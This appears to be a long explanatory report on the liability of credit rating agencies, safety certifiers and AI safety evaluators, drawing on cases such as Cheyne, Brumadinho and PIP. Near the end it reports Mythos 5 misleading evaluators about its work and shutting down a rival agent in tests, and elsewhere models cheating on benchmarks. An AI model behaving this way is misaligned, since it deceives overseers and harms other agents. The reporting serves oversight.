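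The investors still had to prove fraud, including scienter, reliance and a loss caused by the false ratings. Gass, Kim and Twiss warned in *The Changing Landscape For Credit Rating Agencies* that significant obstacles remained. The investors had sought more than $7 billion for everyone who bought the notes, but the court refused to let them sue as a class, according to Davis Polk, which represented Morgan Stanley, the seller of the notes. In 2012 Scheindlin also let them pursue a claim of negligent misrepresentation (carelessly giving false information). In a separate suit over a similar company, Rhinebridge, the agencies objected in their *Ratings Agencies Motion for Reconsideration* (2012) that the supposedly select group consisted of thousands of institutions. The agencies and Morgan Stanley settled the Cheyne case in April 2013, two weeks before trial, according to the investors' lawyers,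 Robbins Geller, so no jury decided whether the agencies had believed their own ratings.

The California pension fund CalPERS put $1.3 billion into top-rated notes from Cheyne and two similar vehicles, and later sued the rating agencies for negligent misrepresentation under California law. It did not have to prove intent, but it did have to show that the agencies had no reasonable ground for believing the ratings, that it had justifiably relied on them, and that this caused its loss. The agencies tried to end the case early under a state law that protects free speech. In 2014 an appeals court let CalPERS continue, partly because the vehicles kept their assets secret and investors could not check the ratings themselves. S&P settled for $125 million in 2015 and Moody's for $130 million in 2016.

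Investors won a full judgment against S&P in Australia. ABN AMRO, a Dutch bank, designed notes that were a complicated bet on corporate defaults, and S&P rated them AAA. Local councils in New South Wales, including Bathurst, bought the notes in 2006 and lost more than 90% of their money within two years. The councils had to prove that S&P owed them a duty of care, that a competent agency would not have given the rating, and that they had relied on it. The trial judge found in 2012 that S&P had accepted the bank's figure of 15% for a measure of market volatility without calculating it, and that the true figure was nearly twice as high. S&P argued that it had no duty to investors it had never dealt with and that it had told them in disclaimers not to rely on the rating. The judge rejected both arguments because S&P knew that the bank wanted the rating to sell the notes. An appeals court upheld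 the ruling in 2014.

The US Justice Department sued S&P under a 1989 law that provides civil penalties for fraud affecting federally insured banks. The department had to prove intent to defraud, but only on the balance of probabilities, and did not have to show that any particular investor had relied on a rating. Its case centred on S&P's claims that its ratings were objective and free of commercial influence. S&P called those claims puffery, but Judge David Carter refused in 2013 to dismiss the case on that ground. In February 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the federal government, 19 states and the District of Columbia. S&P admitted no violation of law but acknowledged that concern for its business had influenced decisions about updating its models. Moody's paid nearly $864 million in January 2017 and acknowledged that it had rated some securities by a more lenient standard than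 its published one.

The Justice Department's approach would suit a case against an AI evaluator. A plaintiff would struggle to prove that "low risk" was the wrong conclusion, but it would be easier to show that the evaluator had departed from its published method or let a customer influence the result, because emails and test records could prove it.

### The failed attempt to make agencies liable as experts

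In 1982 the SEC adopted Rule 436(g) so that companies would be free to tell investors their credit ratings. The rule exempted recognised rating agencies from the consent requirement for experts and from the Section 11 liability that comes with consenting. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in response to the financial crisis, repealed the exemption in July 2010.

The agencies announced that they would not consent to having their ratings included in prospectuses. Companies issuing ordinary corporate bonds could leave the ratings out, but SEC rules required issuers of asset-backed securities, such as bundles of car loans, to disclose in the prospectus any rating that was a condition of the sale. These issuers could not lawfully include a rating without the agency's consent or sell the securities without disclosing it, so public offerings stopped. On the first day of the new regime, the SEC's staff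 told Ford's finance company that they would not object if it left the ratings out. This relief was due to end in January 2011, but the staff extended it indefinitely in November 2010.

The repeal removed ratings from the one document where the agencies would have been liable for them, but buyers continued to see the ratings in press releases and on the agencies' websites.

Many people concluded that liability can make an intermediary withdraw instead of doing better work. For example, if an agency earns $500,000 for rating a $1 billion bond and might owe $300 million if the rating is wrong, a 1 in 600 chance of having to pay cancels out the fee. A similar withdrawal happened in Australia in 2010, when agencies had to join a complaints resolution scheme to serve retail investors and the big three chose licences that covered only professional investors.

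Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015), found that after the act, agencies gave companies lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and investors learned less from their downgrades. The agencies seem to have protected themselves by rating companies more pessimistically. However, the act changed several rules at once, including how easily investors could accuse an agency of recklessness, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the repeal.

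The episode is weaker evidence than it looks, because the SEC yielded on the first day. The agencies earned their fees from issuers who needed ratings, and nobody knows how long they would have held out. They also never stopped issuing ratings. Auditors have accepted Section 11 liability for decades, and companies cannot go public without them, so auditors can charge for the risk. Since 2013, the European Union has let investors sue agencies for intentional or grossly negligent breaches of its rules, and the agencies still operate there.

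The rating agencies' conduct after 2008 is better read as evidence that intermediaries avoid liability when they can do so without losing much business. AI evaluators are in that position because no US securities rule requires a developer to include an outside safety evaluation in its prospectus. An evaluator can refuse consent to include its evaluation and still be paid for its tests.

### Credit ratings of AI developers

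By early December 2026, at least two of the companies behind frontier models had credit ratings. In June, Moody's, Fitch and S&P rated SpaceX, which owns xAI, at Baa1, BBB+ and BBB respectively, Reuters reported. All three ratings are *investment grade*, the range that many pension funds and insurers must keep to. Anthropic has a BB+, one notch below that range, from the smaller Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA). None of the three larger agencies is known to have published a rating of Anthropic, but bond fund managers expect a grade in the BB range, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026).

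The grade affects what Anthropic pays to borrow. It has a $15 billion credit line on which it would pay 0.75 percentage points over a benchmark rate with an A rating and 1.25 points with a BBB-, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). If it borrowed the full amount, the difference would cost $75 million a year. The banks would also give up their guarantees and security if two of the big three rated Anthropic investment grade. (Anthropic could describe these terms in its prospectus without any agency's consent, because SEC staff allow a company to mention ratings when it explains its borrowing costs.)

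The agencies seem to have said little about safety. Euronews (2026) reported that Moody's had warned of SpaceX's dependence on Musk, whose voting power limits independent oversight by the board. That could matter for safety, but Moody's raised it as a risk to lenders. Press accounts of KBRA's rating do not mention tests of Claude. CoinGape's *Anthropic Secures BB+ Credit Rating as Wall Street Prepares $60 Billion* reports that KBRA saw only revenue, adjusted operating income and internal forecasts. That was too little for a full financial model, so its analysts used a risk scoring system.

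Agencies have some reason to leave safety out of their credit ratings. A rating covers only the risk that a borrower won't repay, so it excludes most harm to outsiders. It would also be irrelevant in the worst case because, as thezvi observed, Anthropic's bonds and shares would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

Bond prices do not separate safety risk from a developer's other risks either. KBRA's rating covered about $4.4 billion of junior debt in a $35 billion deal to buy chips for Anthropic. The junior debt paid 8.5%, while the senior debt, which the chip company Broadcom guarantees, paid 5.75%. If a failure left junior lenders with 30% of their money, the extra 2.75 points would compensate them for about a 3.5% annual chance of failure (2.75 ÷ (108.5 − 30), for a one-year loan). That 3.5% includes every way Anthropic could fail, such as running out of money to pay for its computing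 contracts.

GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* noted that many observers saw similarities to the years before 2008. Banks were again lobbying for high ratings, this time for OpenAI and Anthropic, and the agencies again had little history on which to base them. The main difference so far is that the lobbying has not produced an investment-grade rating for Anthropic. Investors can also read Anthropic's accounts, whereas investors in Cheyne could not see what it owned.

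KBRA rated the chip debt in June, but the press did not report the rating until October. If only buyers of the debt had received it before then, Scheindlin's reasoning would weaken KBRA's free-speech defence against a suit by investors. The investors would still have to show that KBRA did not believe the rating or had no reasonable basis for it. They could hardly sue over safety unless KBRA had made some claim about it.

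### Published safety grades

The best-known safety grades come from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. It aims to put "reputational pressure" on developers by making their safety practices easy to compare. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas and sent the companies a survey, which five of the nine answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area and then averaged the six areas. These are the overall grades and three of the six areas:

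| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies say and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It also acknowledges that it is hard to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little. A developer can therefore raise its grade by publishing more. Information sharing, in which Anthropic got a B+, counts for a sixth of the total, and one of its indicators is whether the company answered the survey. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) pointed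 out that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs in use.

Unlike rating agencies, which depend on issuers' fees, the institute does not depend on fees from developers, but it has its own policy goals. One of its indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A lender who disagrees with the statement might want to exclude that indicator, but outsiders cannot recalculate the result because the reviewers set no fixed weights and their individual grades are confidential.

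A larger problem for investors is that nobody can test the grades against outcomes. A credit rating agency can count how many of its BB-rated borrowers defaulted over 20 years and adjust its method. With nine companies and no catastrophe so far, investors cannot know whether a C+ developer is less likely to cause one than a D+ developer, or by how much.

Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, measures how models behave instead of judging companies. Its tracker, launched in December 2026, covers 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to get a good score in 0.8% of trials, compared with 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 models were the best at resisting hidden malicious instructions, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3% to 2.5% of the time. An investor can check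 these figures more easily than a letter grade, because another laboratory could repeat the tests. But the figures describe particular models, and a developer may replace a model within months.

An investor who lost money after relying on the institute's C+ would have almost no chance of winning damages. The institute publishes its grades publicly, presents them as expert judgements and says that it has not verified the companies' claims. US courts would very probably treat the grades as protected opinion. If the SEC regarded the reviewers as experts, a developer might need their consent to quote the grade in its prospectus, and they would have strong reasons to refuse.

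### Europe's rules for ESG ratings

Investors also use ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters. These ratings often conflict. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) found an average correlation of only 0.54 between the ratings of six providers. According to OneStop ESG, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) has applied to providers since 2 July 2026. Its rules resemble those for credit rating agencies.

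A provider generally needs authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), with lighter rules for small firms. It must publish its methods, review them every year and keep records for at least five years. Before it first rates a company, it must give the company at least two full working days to point out factual errors. Analysts may not trade in the securities of companies they rate. Rated companies may still pay for their ratings, but the provider may not sell consulting services. If applied to AI, the consulting ban could be the most disruptive of these rules, since a firm that tests models may also want to advise developers on fixing them. It would have to put the two businesses in separate companies.

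ESMA can fine or suspend providers, but it may not interfere with the content of a rating. Providers must also state that each rating is their own opinion, which is the defence credit rating agencies used in court. The regulation gives investors no right to sue like the one they have over credit ratings.

Whether the regulation covers an AI safety grade depends on who issues it and what it grades. An ESG rating is an opinion or score on environmental, social, human rights or governance factors, based on an established method and a defined scale, whatever the provider calls it. Whistleblower protection is a governance factor and privacy a social one, so a grade that includes them probably qualifies. A grade based only on whether a developer's models could help to build weapons is less certain. No regulator is known to have ruled on the question, but the text suggests these answers:

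| Assessment | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Future of Life Institute's free index | No | It is a nonprofit that publishes for non-commercial purposes |
| The same index, if companies had to pay to be graded | Probably | The exemption ends when a nonprofit charges the companies it rates |
| A commercial firm's grades of developers, sold to EU banks | Probably | The rules apply even if the firm is based outside the EU |
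| A score for one AI model | Probably not | The definition covers companies and financial products, and a model is neither |
| A credit rating that takes safety into account | No | Separate EU rules govern credit ratings |
| A private assessment for a single lender | No | The provider does not publish or distribute it |
| A grade produced only to certify a developer | No | The regulation exempts ratings made solely for certification and not for investment decisions |

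## The Brumadinho dam: liability of a safety certifier

A certifier inspects a product, a structure or a company's procedures and declares that what it inspected meets a standard. Outsiders can often check a certificate more easily than a credit rating, because another engineer can redo the calculation. In 2018 the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a testing company based in Munich, declared that a mining dam near the town of Brumadinho was stable. The dam collapsed on 25 January 2019 and killed 270 people. Its owner, the iron ore company Vale, had told investors that all its dams were certified.

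### A safety factor of 1.09

Mining companies store tailings, the wet waste from processing ore, behind dams. The dam at Brumadinho was 86 metres high and stood partly on older layers of its own tailings, which can suddenly lose strength and flow like a liquid.

Engineers measure a dam's stability by its *safety factor*, the strength of its material divided by the load it has to resist. A dam with a factor of 1.0 is about to fail. The accepted international minimum for this kind of calculation was 1.3, but TÜV SÜD based its certificate on a factor of 1.09, according to Folhapress' *Ação civil na Alemanha contra empresa ligada a Brumadinho tem novas audiências* (2026). A margin is needed because nobody can measure the strength of a whole dam exactly. If the true strength is 10% below the estimate, a dam with an estimated factor of 1.3 still stands at 1.17, but one with an estimated factor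 of 1.09 drops to 0.98 and fails.

TÜV SÜD maintains that it followed Brazilian rules. The Brazilian standard at the time left the minimum for this calculation to the engineers' judgement, and TÜV SÜD's engineers chose 1.05.

TÜV SÜD's staff also had a reason to declare the dam stable. A Brazilian mine must file a stability declaration from a specialist auditor twice a year or stop using the dam. Prosecutors in the state of Minas Gerais say that emails from May 2018 show TÜV SÜD's Brazilian staff and a German manager knew the dam was unstable and gave in to pressure from Vale, according to iG's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026). Victims' lawyers say the messages also include warnings that TÜV SÜD could lose contracts with Vale if it refused to certify the dam, according to TNOnline's *Tribunal de Munique realiza audiências em processo contra TÜV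 SÜD*. Prosecutors add that other certifiers had already pointed out risks at the dam. The consultancy Potamos had calculated a safety factor of 1.06 in 2017, and Vale continued with TÜV SÜD alone.

Vale had more power over its certifier than banks had over the rating agencies, because TÜV SÜD could lose other work from Vale as well as the certification job. An AI evaluator with only two or three large customers would be in a similar position.

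### What Vale told investors

The SEC (2022) sued Vale in April 2022. It alleged that Vale had manipulated safety audits and obtained fraudulent stability certificates since 2016, and that the collapse had reduced Vale's market value by more than $4 billion. Vale had meanwhile assured investors in its sustainability reports that all its dams were certified as stable.

That statement was literally true, because Vale had the certificates. But investors would take it to mean that the certifiers had reached their conclusions freely, and the SEC alleged that Vale knew they had not. An AI developer that writes "an independent evaluator reviewed our model" takes the same risk if it chose that evaluator because a stricter one had refused to approve the model.

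Vale settled in March 2023 for a $25 million penalty and $30.9 million in repaid gains and interest, according to the SEC's *Brazilian Mining Company to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle Charges* (2023). Vale neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing on the claims it settled. The SEC agreed not to oppose Vale's request to dismiss the allegations of intentional fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Vale to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle SEC Suit* (2023). The SEC collected money without having to prove intent, as it had from Boeing six months earlier.

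Shareholders have to prove intent or recklessness, and their class action in New York has gone on since 2019 without a trial. Vale's shares fell more than 8% on the day of the collapse and 18% on the next trading day, according to *Vale S.A*, a page by the investors' lawyers, Kaplan Fox. They fell another 6% on 6 February, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported that inspectors had warned Vale about the dam. In March 2026 Judge Eric Komitee refused to break up the class, but a month later he excluded the investors' expert on damages, according to Vale's law firm, Gibson Dunn (2026). The firm had objected to experts who assume that the share price was inflated by the maximum amount from the first day and then count the whole fall after a disaster as damages.

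Suppose an accident would cost a company $30 a share, and investors think the chance of it is 1% but the company knows it is 11%. Someone who buys the shares overpays by 10% of $30, or $3 a share. If the accident happens, the shares fall by about $30. On Gibson Dunn's view, the buyer can claim something close to $3, because the rest of the loss comes from bad luck that an honest company could also have had. Shareholders answer that nobody would have paid close to the old price for a company known to be hiding a deadly fault. After a disaster involving an AI model, damages could differ tenfold depending on which view prevails.

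### Who has recovered from whom

Almost all the money so far has come from Vale:

| Who is claiming | From whom | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minas Gerais and residents of the region | Vale | A 2021 settlement worth about R$37.7 billion |
| SEC | Vale | Settled for $55.9 million in 2023 |
| Shareholders | Vale | Class action continues, no trial yet |
| 1,456 relatives and survivors, and two towns | TÜV SÜD | Suit in Munich for more than €600 million, ruling expected in 2027 |
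| Shareholders | TÜV SÜD | No known claim |

The 2021 settlement included R$4.4 billion for payments to residents. Those payments ended in October 2025, and a state court then ordered Vale to fund further monthly aid. Vale is contesting the order, but in November the president of Brazil's Supreme Federal Court let families draw the money for now, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Court Revives Aid for Dam Victims* (2026).

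The Munich court is applying Brazilian law, because EU rules generally apply the law of the country where the harm occurred. The claimants argue that if TÜV SÜD had refused the certificate, the authorities would have restricted the mine and evacuated people. TÜV SÜD answers that the dam was stable when it signed, that an official inspection two months before the collapse raised no concerns, and that nobody has proved that its certificate caused the disaster. The last point has some support, since a Barcelona research centre concluded in 2021 that drilling into the dam on the day it collapsed could have triggered the failure. But engineers require a margin of safety partly so that a dam can survive such a disturbance.

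The claimants also have to connect the German parent to a certificate that its Brazilian subsidiary issued. Their lawyer says the Brazilian staff had doubts and showed a German engineer a presentation before the decision to certify. One of the Brazilian engineers testified on 2 December that he had not discussed technical questions with the German engineer, according to dpa's *270 Tote bei Dammbruch in Brasilien*. A court-appointed professor of geotechnics still has to assess whether the dam's safety factor of 1.09 was high enough.

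A criminal trial of Vale and TÜV SÜD employees began in Brazil in February 2026. Prosecutors in Munich have investigated a German manager since 2019 without bringing charges, and they have until January 2029 to do so, according to *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*, a statement by ECCHR, a human rights group that supports the victims.

### Claims by people who did not hire the certifier

A certifier's client can sue it for breach of contract. An investor has no contract with the certifier, so they usually have to sue for negligent misrepresentation, as CalPERS did over careless credit ratings. US courts have argued for a century over who may bring this claim, because thousands of strangers may read a careless report and lose money on it.

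The earliest leading case was *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922). A seller of beans hired public weighers to weigh 905 bags and send a copy of the certificate to the buyer. The weighers overstated the weight by nearly 12,000 pounds, and the buyer overpaid. New York's highest court let the buyer recover the money from the weighers because they knew the certificate was for the buyer's use in that one sale.

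Nine years later the same judge, Benjamin Cardozo, refused to go further. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), auditors gave a rubber importer 32 signed copies of a balance sheet that showed a net worth of over $1 million, when the importer was in fact insolvent. A finance company the auditors had never heard of lent the importer money after seeing a copy. Cardozo held that the lender could not sue for negligence, because auditors would then face liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He let the lender pursue a fraud claim, because vouching for figures without genuinely believing them is more than carelessness.

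In *Credit Alliance v. Arthur Andersen* (1985), New York turned this into a test, often called the near-privity rule because it requires a relationship close to a contract. The auditor must have known that the client would use the report for a particular purpose and that a known party would rely on it for that purpose. The auditor must also have done something that linked it to that party. The lender in *Credit Alliance* lost because it had received the audited accounts from the borrower and had no dealings with the auditor. In a companion case, the court allowed a bank to sue because its borrower's auditors had spoken to it repeatedly.

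Most states follow section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of US law by the American Law Institute. Under this section, a careless professional is liable to a limited group of people whom the professional intends to guide, or knows the client intends to guide, in a particular transaction or a similar one. The professional does not need to know their names or speak to them. For example, if an evaluator knows that a developer will use its report to seek a loan from a few banks, any of those banks can sue under the Restatement, even if the developer had not yet chosen them. In New York, a bank would also need some contact with the evaluator.

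California adopted a version of the Restatement rule in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992). Osborne Computer reported a small profit for 1982 when it had lost about $3 million. Investors put money into the company before a planned share offering and lost it when Osborne went bankrupt in 1983. A jury awarded them $4.3 million against the auditor, Arthur Young, for negligence, but California's Supreme Court overturned the award. Lower courts had let anyone sue if the auditor could have foreseen their reliance. The Supreme Court limited claims for negligent misrepresentation to people whom the auditor meant to influence in a specific type of transaction. The auditor must know, with near certainty, that this particular group will rely on its report. The court thought that banks and investors could protect themselves by doing their own checks or paying for their own audit.

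Safety certifiers can be liable under these rules too. In *Otto Candies* (2003), a shipping company agreed to buy a ferry on condition that a Japanese ship-inspection society certified it. The society, which knew about the sale, issued the certificate, and the buyer then found serious defects. A federal appeals court applied the Restatement and upheld an award to the buyer, even though the seller had hired the society.

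Vale's shareholders would probably lose a negligence claim against TÜV SÜD under all three approaches. TÜV SÜD wrote its declarations for Vale and the Brazilian mining regulator. It had no dealings with shareholders in New York, and there were too many of them to count as a limited group. The Restatement makes an exception for information that the law requires someone to provide, but only for the people that law is meant to protect. Brazil's law requiring dam certificates is meant to protect people who live and work below the dam.

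Shareholders also face a 1998 federal statute, SLUSA, which bars most class actions that use state law to complain of false statements about listed shares. A group of funds left the Vale class action to sue separately and added a fraud claim under state law. Komitee dismissed that claim under SLUSA because the funds' suit was running in the same court as the class action, according to A&O Shearman's *Eastern District Of New York Narrows Opt-Out Securities Suit* (2026). Shareholders of a listed AI developer who wanted to sue an evaluator under state law would therefore usually have to do so alone or in groups of 50 or fewer, so only large investors are likely to try.

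### Injured people and the PIP breast implants

Courts are more willing to let strangers sue a certifier over physical injuries than over lost money. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped and was hurt in new shoes that carried the magazine's seal of approval. She said the publisher had not tested them properly. People hurt in a disaster that an AI model contributed to might likewise have a better claim against the model's evaluator than the developer's shareholders would. The victims would still have to show that a competent evaluation would have prevented the harm.

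Europe's best-known case concerns Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier unrelated to TÜV SÜD, had approved PIP's quality system since 1997. It usually announced its visits, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. French regulators uncovered the fraud in 2010. By then several hundred thousand women had the implants. Because PIP was bankrupt, many of them sued TÜV Rheinland.

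Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sought €40,000. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in her case that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or examine the manufacturer's business records unless it had evidence that the implants might break the rules. The court left compensation to national law, and Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim. French courts were harder on TÜV Rheinland. A Paris appeals court found it negligent in 2021, in a case brought by about 2,700 women, and French judges faulted it for not comparing PIP's purchases of approved silicone with the number of implants it made.

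The courts disagreed about how suspicious a certifier has to be of the company that pays it. The French view is close to the one Judge McLean took in BarChris of the banks, which had asked good questions but had not checked the answers. It is also more practical for AI, because a developer that wants to deceive an evaluator controls which model the evaluator sees, and checking against the server logs takes little effort.

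TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's procedures, but patients understandably took the certificate to mean that somebody had tested the implants. The same confusion is likely with AI. If an evaluator has reviewed only a developer's safety framework without testing any model, investors may not realize this when the developer mentions an "independent safety review".

### Why federal fraud law seldom reaches those who help

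Shareholders who cannot sue a certifier for negligence may try to sue under Rule 10b-5 instead. They must then prove scienter. The Supreme Court has decided in four cases how far liability under the rule extends beyond the company that deceived investors.

*Central Bank of Denver* (1994) concerned the trustee for $26 million of bonds that financed a property development in Colorado. The trustee was supposed to ensure that the land was worth at least 160% of the debt. It learned that the valuation was probably out of date, but agreed to delay an independent check until after the latest bonds had been sold. The issuer then defaulted. The Court held, by five votes to four, that investors can sue a defendant under Rule 10b-5 only if it broke the rule itself, and not merely for *aiding and abetting*, or helping, another person's fraud.

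Investors then tried to describe companies that had helped with a fraud as participants in the scheme. In *Stoneridge* (2008), the cable company Charter overpaid two suppliers by $20 for each TV box, and they returned the money by buying advertising from it. Charter recorded the advertising payments as revenue and met its targets. The Supreme Court ruled for the suppliers because investors had relied on Charter's accounts and knew nothing about the suppliers' deals.

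*Janus* (2011) limited who counts as the maker of a false statement. An investment adviser had helped write the prospectuses of funds it managed, but the funds were legally separate and had issued the documents themselves. The Court held that only the person with ultimate authority over a statement makes it, and compared the adviser to a speechwriter. Komitee applied this rule in the Vale funds' suit and dismissed an executive from the case because the funds could not attribute any false statement to that person, A&O Shearman reported.

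The Court narrowed this protection in *Lorenzo* (2019). Francis Lorenzo, a banker at a small brokerage, emailed two potential investors that a company had $10 million in confirmed assets, though he knew the company had written off nearly all of them. His boss had supplied the wording, so Lorenzo was not the statement's maker, but the Court held that someone who knowingly sends a false statement to investors takes part in a fraudulent scheme. That would cover an evaluator that forwarded a report it knew to be false to investors, but probably not one that only gave the report to the developer.

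But investors cannot turn every false statement into a scheme by calling it one. The funds suing Vale tried, and Komitee rejected their scheme claim because, as A&O Shearman put it, they had merely paired the false statements with conclusory assertions of a scheme.

The SEC has more power than investors to sue those who help a securities fraud. Congress responded to *Central Bank* in 1995 by letting the SEC sue people who knowingly give substantial help, and in 2010 it extended this to reckless help. The SEC does not have to show that any investor relied on the helper. But it sued only Vale over Brumadinho and has not explained why it left out TÜV SÜD. One difficulty would have been that TÜV SÜD's engineers in Brazil may have known a lot about the dam but nothing about what Vale was telling investors in New York.

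### Disclaimers

Certifiers and evaluators try to limit their liability in advance, and the wording determines how well this works.

A restriction on use, such as "prepared solely for the developer; nobody else may rely on this report", is meant to guard against claims by third parties. It is evidence that the evaluator did not intend to guide investors, which matters under the Restatement, New York and California tests. An investor who has read the restriction will also find it harder to argue that relying on the report was reasonable. But if an evaluator signs a report containing this restriction and then presents its findings to the developer's lenders, a court may well decide that it meant the lenders to rely on them.

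An evaluator can limit the scope of its statement by telling readers what it did. "We tested version 3 for help with biological weapons, over two weeks, without access to the model's weights" does not cover cyberattacks or version 4, so a failure in either would not make it false. Limiting scope is the better protection for an honest evaluator, and it also gives investors useful information.

General disclaimers of responsibility have had mixed results in court. In *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1963), an English bank told an advertising agency's bank that a customer of the English bank was creditworthy for its ordinary business, but gave the reference "without responsibility". The agency lost about £17,000 when the customer failed. Britain's highest court accepted that a careless adviser can owe a duty to a stranger, but ruled that the disclaimer prevented one in this case. The Australian judge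 in the Bathurst case gave S&P's disclaimers much less weight. A plausible reason is that the English bank gave its reference for free, whereas S&P charged for its rating. An AI evaluator that charges for a report written to reassure lenders is closer to S&P.

A disclaimer rarely protects someone who knows the statement is false. An evaluator's contract with the developer may also cap the evaluator's liability, for instance at its fee, but the cap does not bind investors who never signed the contract. To protect itself from their claims, the evaluator can forbid the developer to quote the report without permission. If the developer quotes it anyway, the evaluator should object publicly, because an investor could later treat its silence as approval.

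### An evaluator that gets it wrong

Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $400,000 to test a new model. The evaluator writes that the model is "unlikely to pose catastrophic risk". (Evaluators of frontier models usually write more detailed and hedged conclusions.) The developer quotes this conclusion to three lenders in a private bond sale, as the evaluator knew it would, and repeats it in a press release. Four months later, criminals use the model to shut down a power grid, and the developer goes bankrupt. One lender loses $70 million, and a shareholder who had read the press release loses $50,000.

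The disaster does not prove that the evaluator was careless. If "unlikely" meant a 2% chance, about one model in 50 with that description would cause a catastrophe even if the evaluator judged every one correctly. The word also has no agreed meaning, so the evaluator could claim afterwards to have had 10% in mind. The lender needs evidence of a mistake in the work, and here it finds one, because the evaluator had tested an older version of the model by accident. If the evaluator did not know this, these are the likely results of a negligence claim:

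| Rule | Lender, no disclaimer | Lender, "nobody else may rely on this report" | Shareholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | Can sue, because the evaluator knew the developer would show the report to lenders in this sale | Probably cannot sue | Cannot sue, because the public is not a limited group |
| New York | Can sue only if the evaluator also dealt with the lender, for instance on a call | Almost certainly cannot sue | Cannot sue |
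| California | Can sue if the evaluator was nearly certain that these lenders would rely on the report | Probably cannot sue | Cannot sue |

Even if the lender is allowed to sue, it must still show that it relied on the sentence and that the untested version was more dangerous than the tested one. If it succeeds, it could claim up to $70 million, or 175 times the evaluator's fee. Few evaluators could pay that, so the lender would mainly be seeking a payout from the evaluator's insurance.

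If the developer had cut the disclaimer from the quotation, the lender could say it had no reason to doubt the sentence. The evaluator could still cite the full report as evidence that it never meant to guide lenders. That argument would be weak if the evaluator had approved the shortened quotation.

Suppose the evaluator's lead tester had watched the model plan an attack on a power grid, and left this out of the report because the developer threatened to end the contract. The disclaimer would no longer protect the evaluator much. The lender could sue for fraud under any state's law, without meeting the special tests for negligence.

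Under Rule 10b-5, the result would depend on how the sentence reached the investor. If the evaluator published the report on its own website, the evaluator made the statement. A shareholder could then sue it, and could use the presumption of reliance if the report affected the share price. If the evaluator emailed the report to the lenders, they could also use *Lorenzo*. But if the evaluator gave the report only to the developer, the developer decided whether to quote it in the press release, and so is probably the maker of the statement under *Janus*. The shareholder could still argue that the press release presented the words as the evaluator's own. If that argument failed, only the SEC could pursue the evaluator under federal law, for aiding the developer's fraud.

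The developer's own liability is easier to establish. It made the threat, so when it quoted the report's favourable conclusion, it knew the conclusion was unreliable. If the developer had honestly believed the report, the shareholder would have no fraud claim against it either. Buyers could still sue under Section 11 if the quoted sentence had appeared in a prospectus, and could also sue the evaluator if it had consented to appear there as an expert.

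## METR's review of Anthropic's risk report: checking safety without a known answer

A reviewer who doubts an AI developer's claim about risk mostly has to judge the developer's argument, because AI models have no safety factor like the one an engineer can recalculate after testing a dam's material. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley, California, reviewed the argument in part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. It published the review on 20 October, six days before Anthropic made its prospectus public.

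### The claim under review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers three dangers: misalignment, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Misalignment* is a model's tendency to act in ways its developer did not intend. In the part that METR reviewed in October, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of 15 July. That part mainly covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic's staff used internally.

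In February Anthropic had rated the same risk "very low". It raised the rating because of how Mythos 5 behaved in tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (2026). The model misled evaluators about the quality of its work and shut down a rival agent when several were competing in a shared workspace.

Anthropic supported the low rating with a chain of eight claims. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a guide on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic set out this argument more formally than its arguments about the other two dangers. Roughly, Anthropic argued that its models probably could not do serious harm unnoticed, that they were very unlikely to be severely misaligned in a hidden way, and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage if they were.

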